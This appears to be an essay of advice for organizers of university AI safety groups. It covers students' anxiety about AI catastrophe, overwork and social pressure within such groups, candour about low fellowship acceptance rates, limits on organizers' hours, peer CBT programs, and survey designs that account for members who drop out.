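One AI commentator, who considers a catastrophe very likely, published a long set of answers for worried readers in 2023. The main advice is to keep living a normal life and avoid gambles that make sense only if the world ends. The commentator recommends continuing to save, because money would be useful in many strange futures, and Americans can withdraw retirement savings early for a 10% penalty plus tax. The answers also warn against taking on debts you never expect to repay, because they will still come due if the world survives, and against spending everything on a good time, which feels empty after a while. A reader who recently wanted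 to send the piece to someone newly frightened found parts of it outdated, because it gave too much weight to the possibility that AI progress would stall. The advice also assumes that the reader has a normal life to continue, but a 19-year-old is still choosing one, and AI may change what those choices lead to.

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022, updated 2023) is a reading list in which acceptance and grief are prominent. Scammell and DivineMango think different people need different things, and the posts they list disagree. Duncan Sabien suggests judging yourself by whether you did your best with what you had, so that even the worst outcome can't take everything from you. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and very pessimistic writer on AI, recommends, partly in jest, aiming to die "with dignity". Jeffrey Ladish replied that this phrase makes him think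 of a terminally ill patient who is at peace and no longer fighting, and that he prefers to look for whatever chances of winning remain. His objection applies to acceptance generally, which can turn into giving up. Scammell and DivineMango also warn that conversations about these subjects can make existing mental health conditions worse, so an organizer shouldn't send dozens of essays about doom to a student who is already reading about it until four in the morning.

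In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine, a longtime member of the forum LessWrong, asks whether some of the dread has little to do with AI. Perhaps people carry an old, unspoken distress and express it as fear of a real danger. Valentine recalls explaining humanity's problems to a stranger at a retreat, who didn't follow all of it but offered a hug, and Valentine cried. Valentine proposes that people reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and little has changed. The first commenter pointed out that most people who expect powerful AI soon are thinking of the 2030s, so a quiet 2028 would prove little. Valentine also admits that the theory about distress is hard to disprove. An organizer who tells a student that their fear is really about their childhood is dismissing it, as is one who says everything will be fine. The organizer could instead ask "Has anything else been hard lately?",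 which leaves open the possibility that the distress has another source.

The commentator's advice about drastic choices is the safest to pass on in a first conversation. Waiting a few months before dropping out or emptying a savings account usually does little harm, whether or not the student's forecast is right.

### Whether taking action helps

The fourth common piece of advice is to act. A longtime volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, tells every new volunteer that action is the antidote to anxiety. The longtime volunteer had broken down crying one evening after about a year of growing fear, and decided to start a local group. Handing out flyers was terrifying at first, but almost everyone was kind. After one meeting with the volunteer, a state legislator introduced a bill. The volunteer's fear of extinction has since given way to ordinary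 nerves about talking to people and preparing presentations.

Some other evidence supports this. Greenberg linked the relief that some of his survey respondents felt on starting work to behavioral activation, an effective treatment for depression. Patients plan activities, predict how much they will enjoy them, and rate them afterwards, usually higher than they predicted. But these activities are things like seeing friends, so the treatment's effectiveness is a reason to help a withdrawn student get out of their room, whether or not that involves AI safety.

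The volunteer's own story also doesn't fully fit the slogan, because the volunteer was already donating, helping with AI safety projects and campaigning online during the year in which the anxiety grew. Action alone evidently wasn't enough. Meeting people face to face, doing the thing they feared, or seeing results may be what eventually helped. The volunteer now reports being anxious when acting and depressed when not, so the distress hasn't gone away.

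For some students, taking action becomes the problem. Difficulty switching off was the most common complaint in Greenberg's survey, and *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes how people can burn out when they believe they must do something but nothing they do seems to have any effect. In a post on Scammell and DivineMango's list, Anna Salamon argues that exhausting yourself makes sense in a short emergency, but that most people wouldn't help with AI by burning out now. WHO similarly counts helping others as a healthy way to cope after a crisis, and working without rest as an unhealthy one.

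An organizer can offer a frightened student something to do, provided it is small, has an end and involves other people. Helping to set up one event is suitable, but open-ended responsibility for the group's outreach is not. If the student feels unable to skip a week, the task is probably making the fear worse. A student who isn't sleeping should get help with that before taking on a task.

### Other sources of help

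Friends in the group already understand the subject, so the student doesn't have to explain it. But they can make things worse if every conversation becomes an exchange of bad news. A weekly meal where people may talk about AI but don't have to is probably better than a meeting about despair. WHO advises against psychological debriefing, in which a helper leads people through an upsetting event and their reactions to it, because it has proved ineffective. Groups shouldn't make everyone share their feelings after a hard session.

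Campus counselors can assess anxiety and depression and help with sleep and panic even if they have no view on AI. Many services have waiting lists or limit the number of sessions, so organizers should check each term how students can book and what help is available out of hours.

A coach who works with people in AI safety reports that clients struggle to get support from people outside the field. Clients say they don't need friends to agree with them, but their friends lack the background to understand what is upsetting them. Either the conversation becomes a 20-minute explanation of alignment and timelines, or the friend skips straight to reassurance. In therapy, explaining why more computing power matters, or what an AI agent is, can use up most of a session before the client says anything about how they feel. Some clients also expect ridicule. The coach concludes that people need support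 that doesn't take an hour of introduction, more than they need encouragement to seek help.

The coach acknowledges having a professional interest in this, reasoning mostly by analogy with climate scientists, and hearing only from people who chose to talk. The problem is probably real for researchers whose distress is tied to technical details, but it seems smaller for students. A therapist can treat insomnia without understanding AI, and the PauseAI volunteer says that normal tools for anxiety and grief still work. Therapists who know the field are scarce, so a student is better off seeing a competent counselor soon than waiting weeks for a specialist.

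A short written summary would deal with much of the difficulty. The student can adapt this one and hand it over at the start of the first appointment:

> I'm worried that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, maybe within my lifetime. Some leading researchers think this could happen, and others think it's very unlikely. I've read a lot about it, and I don't need you to decide who's right. Since [month], I've been [sleeping about five hours, checking the news all day, missing classes]. It's worst [at night]. I'm also dealing with [a breakup, money, exams]. Being told not to worry hasn't helped, and neither has going through the evidence again. I'd like to be able to [sleep, finish the term, think about AI without panicking].

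Nobody has tested whether this saves time, but it takes a minute to read and puts the symptoms where a therapist will look for them. If the therapist still spends the hour debating AI, the student can ask to talk about sleep instead, or try another therapist.

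## Preventing overwork and checking how members are doing

A group that handles its first session well can still exhaust its members by spring through social pressure, even if nobody tells them to work late. People admire the member who stayed up until two finishing a project, and "What are you doing this summer?" comes to mean "Which safety fellowships did you apply for?"

### How a group wears people out

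Most written complaints about this come from effective altruism groups, where many AI safety groups began. A former president of Columbia University's group described going to a San Francisco conference and a retreat three months after joining. Almost everyone at the retreat said AI safety mattered most, and the student went home agreeing. Others approved of that view, and the student had to defend only the doubts that came later.

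As president, this student asked five participants at the end of an intro fellowship which problem was most pressing. The two who said AI safety were encouraged to apply for conferences and workshops, while the three who said climate change or global health got no follow-up.

The former president's account is mainly about how students come to believe things, and it barely discusses burnout. But the former president warns against friendships that people fear losing if they stop seeming impactful, and someone with that fear can't easily take a term off. The former president knew one group well, and admits probably overrating facilitators' influence, since the people who stay tend to arrive with similar views.

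One person who replied had felt the same pressure, including pressure to give high estimates of AI risk, and suggested that AI safety should have its own movement. Many campus AI safety groups have since become independent of effective altruism. That may have helped effective altruism more than it helped the groups, because a member who comes to doubt the risk is still doubting the group's reason to exist. Organizers can make it easier to have doubts by inviting skeptics back and staying friends with people who leave.

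*EA is bad for mental health* makes a direct connection to burnout, arguing that newcomers learn to treat doing the most good possible as the ideal, which nobody can live up to. In one introductory reading group, students who didn't yet have careers felt they had to explain why they weren't doing more. The essay says little about AI safety, but it notes that people hoping to enter the field tend to ask the author whether they are talented enough and whether they would be taking a place from someone smarter. It acknowledges that it is based on the author's impressions.

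Greenberg also told 80,000 Hours that people can overwork for status. They come to think that being the hardest worker earns them social credit, and carry on past the point where anyone admires it. The host agreed that she wanted to work harder partly so that people would think well of her. Guilt also contributes, and one survey respondent wrote that because the need is unlimited, the feeling of having done enough almost never comes. Greenberg accepts that harsh self-criticism gets results for many high achievers, but says it harms them psychologically. He suggests trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with a friend, on small tasks first.

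As someone pointed out in the August 2026 discussion of Greenberg's survey, the belief that the stakes are enormous draws people into this work and also makes them anxious. A group can't remove that cause entirely, but organizers can avoid adding to the anxiety by thanking people for what they finished rather than for how late they stayed up.

Removing inactive members, a popular policy, probably makes things worse for those who are struggling. At a workshop on how to run groups, about 15 organizers agreed unanimously that groups should be selective about membership, hold members-only events and remove inactive members. Selective groups may well be more committed. But a student who disappears for six weeks may be studying for exams, or depressed, and if removed would lose their friends at a bad time. It would be better to let members pause without giving a reason.

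### If time is short

Some organizers think there isn't time for a gentle pace. An early 2025 guide for AI safety groups starts from forecasts of when AI will be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The guide argues that human safety researchers would be largely obsolete once AI reaches that level, so groups are working to a deadline. It recommends that they favor graduate students and others who could contribute within two or three years, run selective training, and prefer small gatherings to large events.

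Yixiong and Parv describe a similar shift at Georgia Tech in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. They planned to advertise less to undergraduates because a good first-year student needs at least two years to become useful to industry, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research.

Readers disagreed with both. One replied to the guide that people with little experience have often done some of the best safety work, so undergraduates may be the better choice even over two years. A University of Chicago organizer told Yixiong and Parv that student groups have far more influence if there are five or more years left, so they should plan for that case. The organizer added that the students most serious about short timelines tend to drop out, and that three at Chicago had. The organizer thinks short timelines are unlikely and admits that this may bias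 the argument. There is no record of how the three are doing now.

The guide doesn't recommend overwork. It tells leaders to take visible breaks and says emotional support could become a group's most important function as AI advances. But a student who hears "two or three years" might still conclude that they should work every evening.

Greenberg's argument against overwork applies whichever forecast is right. He told 80,000 Hours that working as hard as possible all the time is a poor strategy even for someone who cares only about results. Olympic athletes rest and vary their training, and a runner who always goes at top speed gets injured. Therapists had told the host about a boom-and-bust cycle in which people work intensely, neglect their own needs and crash. These analogies and clinical impressions don't establish how many hours are too many.

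The case for moderate hours depends on how likely organizers are to burn out, which nobody seems to have measured in student groups. In a made-up example, one organizer works 8 hours a week for 50 teaching weeks over two years, a total of 400 hours. Another works 25 hours a week for a 12-week term and then quits, after 300 hours. If the second organizer lasts another term, they reach 600 hours and have done more than the first. Burnout seems quite likely to me for someone who is also taking a degree, especially if they try to keep up 25 hours a week for two years.

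Organizers who expect powerful AI soon can run a selective program for students who ask for one, and list its weekly hours and end date on the application form. Those who expect it later can put more effort into the intro fellowship. Both can limit members' hours, and neither needs to tell 18-year-olds that the world depends on what they do this semester.

### Being honest about careers

Competition for places in the field is severe. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established mentors, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programs accept 1% to 5%. SPAR, which is part-time and online, is easier to get into. Its *Advice for applying* gives fall 2025 acceptance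 rates of 13% for people who applied to one or two projects and 33% for those who applied to six to ten, though the second group may also have been stronger or keener.

These are averages, and Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* points out that an applicant's own chance may be higher, so a low rate is not a good reason to give up. That's fair for a student with relevant research experience, but a first-year without any probably has a below-average chance.

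Applying to fellowships is also a lot of work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged roughly 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work, on applications to seven programs. The MATS application took 22 of those hours and did not lead to an offer, but three other programs made offers. The applications took this long even though yeedrag was a strong applicant, with a first-author paper and an internship testing AI systems for weaknesses.

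If a facilitator tells 20 students that they can all have a huge impact, and lets them assume this means a job in AI safety, most of them will fail by that standard. Lucy and Josh ran programs for over 50 people at UBC and know of about seven who now work in the field. At Georgia Tech, Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of those who take the intro fellowship even become engaged members. A facilitator could say:

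> Some people from this group will work on AI safety, but most won't. The best-known fellowships accept about one applicant in twenty, and some accept fewer. I'll help you apply if you want to. You're just as welcome here if you're going to be a nurse.

Students who do apply need some warning about rejection. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes about seven months of discouraging applications and concludes that beginners can hardly get "entry-level" positions. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collects rejection letters from more than 20 organizations and finds that almost all advised people to reapply. Nearly half recommended the same provider of introductory courses, which is frustrating for someone who has already taken them.

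Student groups reject people too. The UBC group received 58 applications for its first intro program and accepted 32. For some of the other 26, applying may have been their first contact with the field. A good rejection letter would say whether the group lacked space or the applicant needed more preparation, and invite them to something open to everyone.

Students can also enter the field through work other than research. Kairos and Constellation, which run programs for newcomers, say that the field lacks program managers, operations staff and founders, but that ambitious junior people pursue research fellowships even when research doesn't suit them.

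The future nurse needs a reason to keep coming other than a career. She can argue the skeptic's side, help with a dinner, or join a reading group when the topic interests her. Short projects also help. About 12 members of Georgia Tech's group responded to two US government requests for public comment on AI policy, and the group directly involved public policy students and faculty for the first time. Yixiong and Parv recall three weeks of "panicked meetings", so starting earlier would be wise.

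### Keeping the organizers' work finite

After their successful launch event, Lucy and Josh tried to do too much too quickly. The team came up with more good ideas in meetings than it could carry out, and even after it cut the list, the programs took more time and energy than expected. Preparing the weekly policy reading group alone took two to four hours.

A weekly limit on organizers' hours, agreed in September, would help. Eight hours is a reasonable starting point, though it is a guess. Organizers can log their hours for two weeks in October, and if anyone is over the limit, the group cancels or postpones something rather than asking that person to be more efficient.

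Sharing roles lets organizers take time away. At UBC, each program had its own lead, and leadership meetings were required only for people who needed to be there. When Lucy went to London for a fellowship in the second semester, the others took over her responsibilities. A group can check whether each organizer could be away for a month. If someone couldn't, a second person should learn their job next.

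Handover takes longer than people expect. Only one of UBC's first-term participants wanted to lead a discussion group in the second term, and the founders found it hard to identify successors before graduating. They advise approaching engaged members individually and having everyone write up their role before the year ends. Yixiong and Parv recommend how-to guides for repeated tasks and a list of contacts. Successors should be in charge before final exams, so that nobody is running a group and revising at the same time. Lucy and Josh regret not holding an end-of-year party for the leadership team.

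Programs should stop for exams. UBC held a project sprint without mentors in the week before finals, and two people came. An earlier sprint over the reading break produced no projects. The founders concluded that they could have made the sprint compulsory and told students so at the start of the program. That would at least let students plan for it, but I would hold it in a quiet month and keep it optional.

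The weekly reading is easier to limit. Organizers at the workshop voted nine to two for reading during the session instead of setting it as homework, because many participants don't do the homework properly. Reading during the session also keeps a 90-minute commitment to 90 minutes.

The same organizers all wanted social events every week or two. Some should have nothing to do with AI, such as a film, a meal or a soccer team. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that people often try to replace bad rest, like scrolling, with something productive, which leaves them just as tired. A weekend hackathon meant to be fun has the same problem.

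### Peer-guided CBT groups

Some members will be under strain but still coping, and may want more help than a lighter schedule. The nonprofit Rethink Wellbeing runs the CBT Lab, an online program in which a trained volunteer leads a small group through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. The groups meet for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks and again in week 12. Applications for the winter 2026–27 round closed in October. That round was free, apart from a refundable deposit of up to $200.

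According to Rethink Wellbeing, past participants, about a third of them students, reported a 16% rise in wellbeing and a fall of roughly 20% to 30% in symptoms of depression and anxiety. They also reported about eight more productive working hours a week, which may not be a benefit for someone who already overworks.

We can't tell how much of this the program caused. People often sign up for help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. Participants in the first round were also highly selected. More than 350 people applied and 55 took part, according to Rethink Wellbeing's *Applications Open*. The organization had hoped to run a randomized trial in 2024, but it acknowledges that in the controlled trial it now reports, participants chose their own format and there was no untreated group. The same limits apply to *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help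 Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated routine data from the program and compared formats that participants had chosen.

A similar program has better evidence. *A Group-Facilitated, Internet-Based Intervention to Promote Mental Health and Well-Being* reports a randomized trial among vulnerable university students. Wellbeing, resilience, depression and anxiety improved more in students who took the online group course than in those on a waiting list. This makes it more plausible that the CBT Lab helps, but doesn't show how much.

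The CBT Lab takes four to five hours a week, so an overloaded organizer should drop something before joining. In *Deliver mental-health outcomes similar to 1:1 psychotherapy*, carysj and Isik Akin (2025) offered two or three universities a free pilot in 2026, with student facilitators under clinical supervision. A group that wants a local version could ask whether they plan another. A student with the warning signs described earlier needs counseling first.

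### Checking whether any of this helps

Lucy and Josh asked participants in UBC's first technical intro program the same question twice, which few groups seem to do. Participants anonymously rated their agreement with "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a five-point scale, with 22 answering after session one and 16 after session seven. Their plans barely changed, which surprised Josh, because he had expected strong arguments to win many people over. The result is mildly good news for an organizer worried about career pressure.

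But six fewer people answered the second time, and with anonymous answers nobody can tell which six. This matters even more for distress. Suppose a group the same size asks whether worry about AI is making daily life hard. At the start, 5 of 22 say yes (23%), and at the end, 2 of 16 (12.5%). Distress seems to have almost halved. The same totals fit very different stories, depending on who left:

| Distressed students among the six who left | Distressed among the 16 who stayed, at the start | Same 16, at the end | What happened to those who stayed |
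|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | Fewer were distressed |
| Three | 2 | 2 | No overall change |
| Five | 0 | 2 | Two became distressed |

In the middle row, the whole improvement comes from three unhappy students leaving. In the last row, the program may have done harm even though the results look like an improvement. The numbers are also very small. If seven distressed students were distributed at random across two separate groups of 22 and 16, a gap at least this big would appear about two times in three.

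Organizers can compare the same people's survey answers over time without knowing who they are. Each participant draws a card with a random code at the first session, photographs it, and enters the code on every survey. Some participants will lose their codes, and their answers can then no longer be linked. In a small group, handwriting or an unusual answer can still identify someone, so the form should be online and shouldn't ask about age or degree.

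The anonymous form should also be short. The WHO-5, a free questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. Two questions about the group would also be useful: "Could you skip a week without feeling guilty?" and "Could you say here that you think AI risk is exaggerated, and still feel welcome?" Nobody can follow up on an anonymous cry for help, so the form should list crisis numbers and say whom to contact for a private talk. Josh forgot to repeat the career question in the second semester, so the dates should go in the calendar at the start.

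The people who leave still need a separate message. It should come from someone other than their facilitator, within a week or two of their second absence:

> Hi, we've missed you the last couple of weeks. You don't have to come back or explain. If something about the group put you off or got you down, I'd like to know. You can tell me here or through this anonymous form. If you're just busy, good luck with it. You're still invited to dinner on the 14th.

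Some won't answer, and the group should count them as unknown, not as fine.
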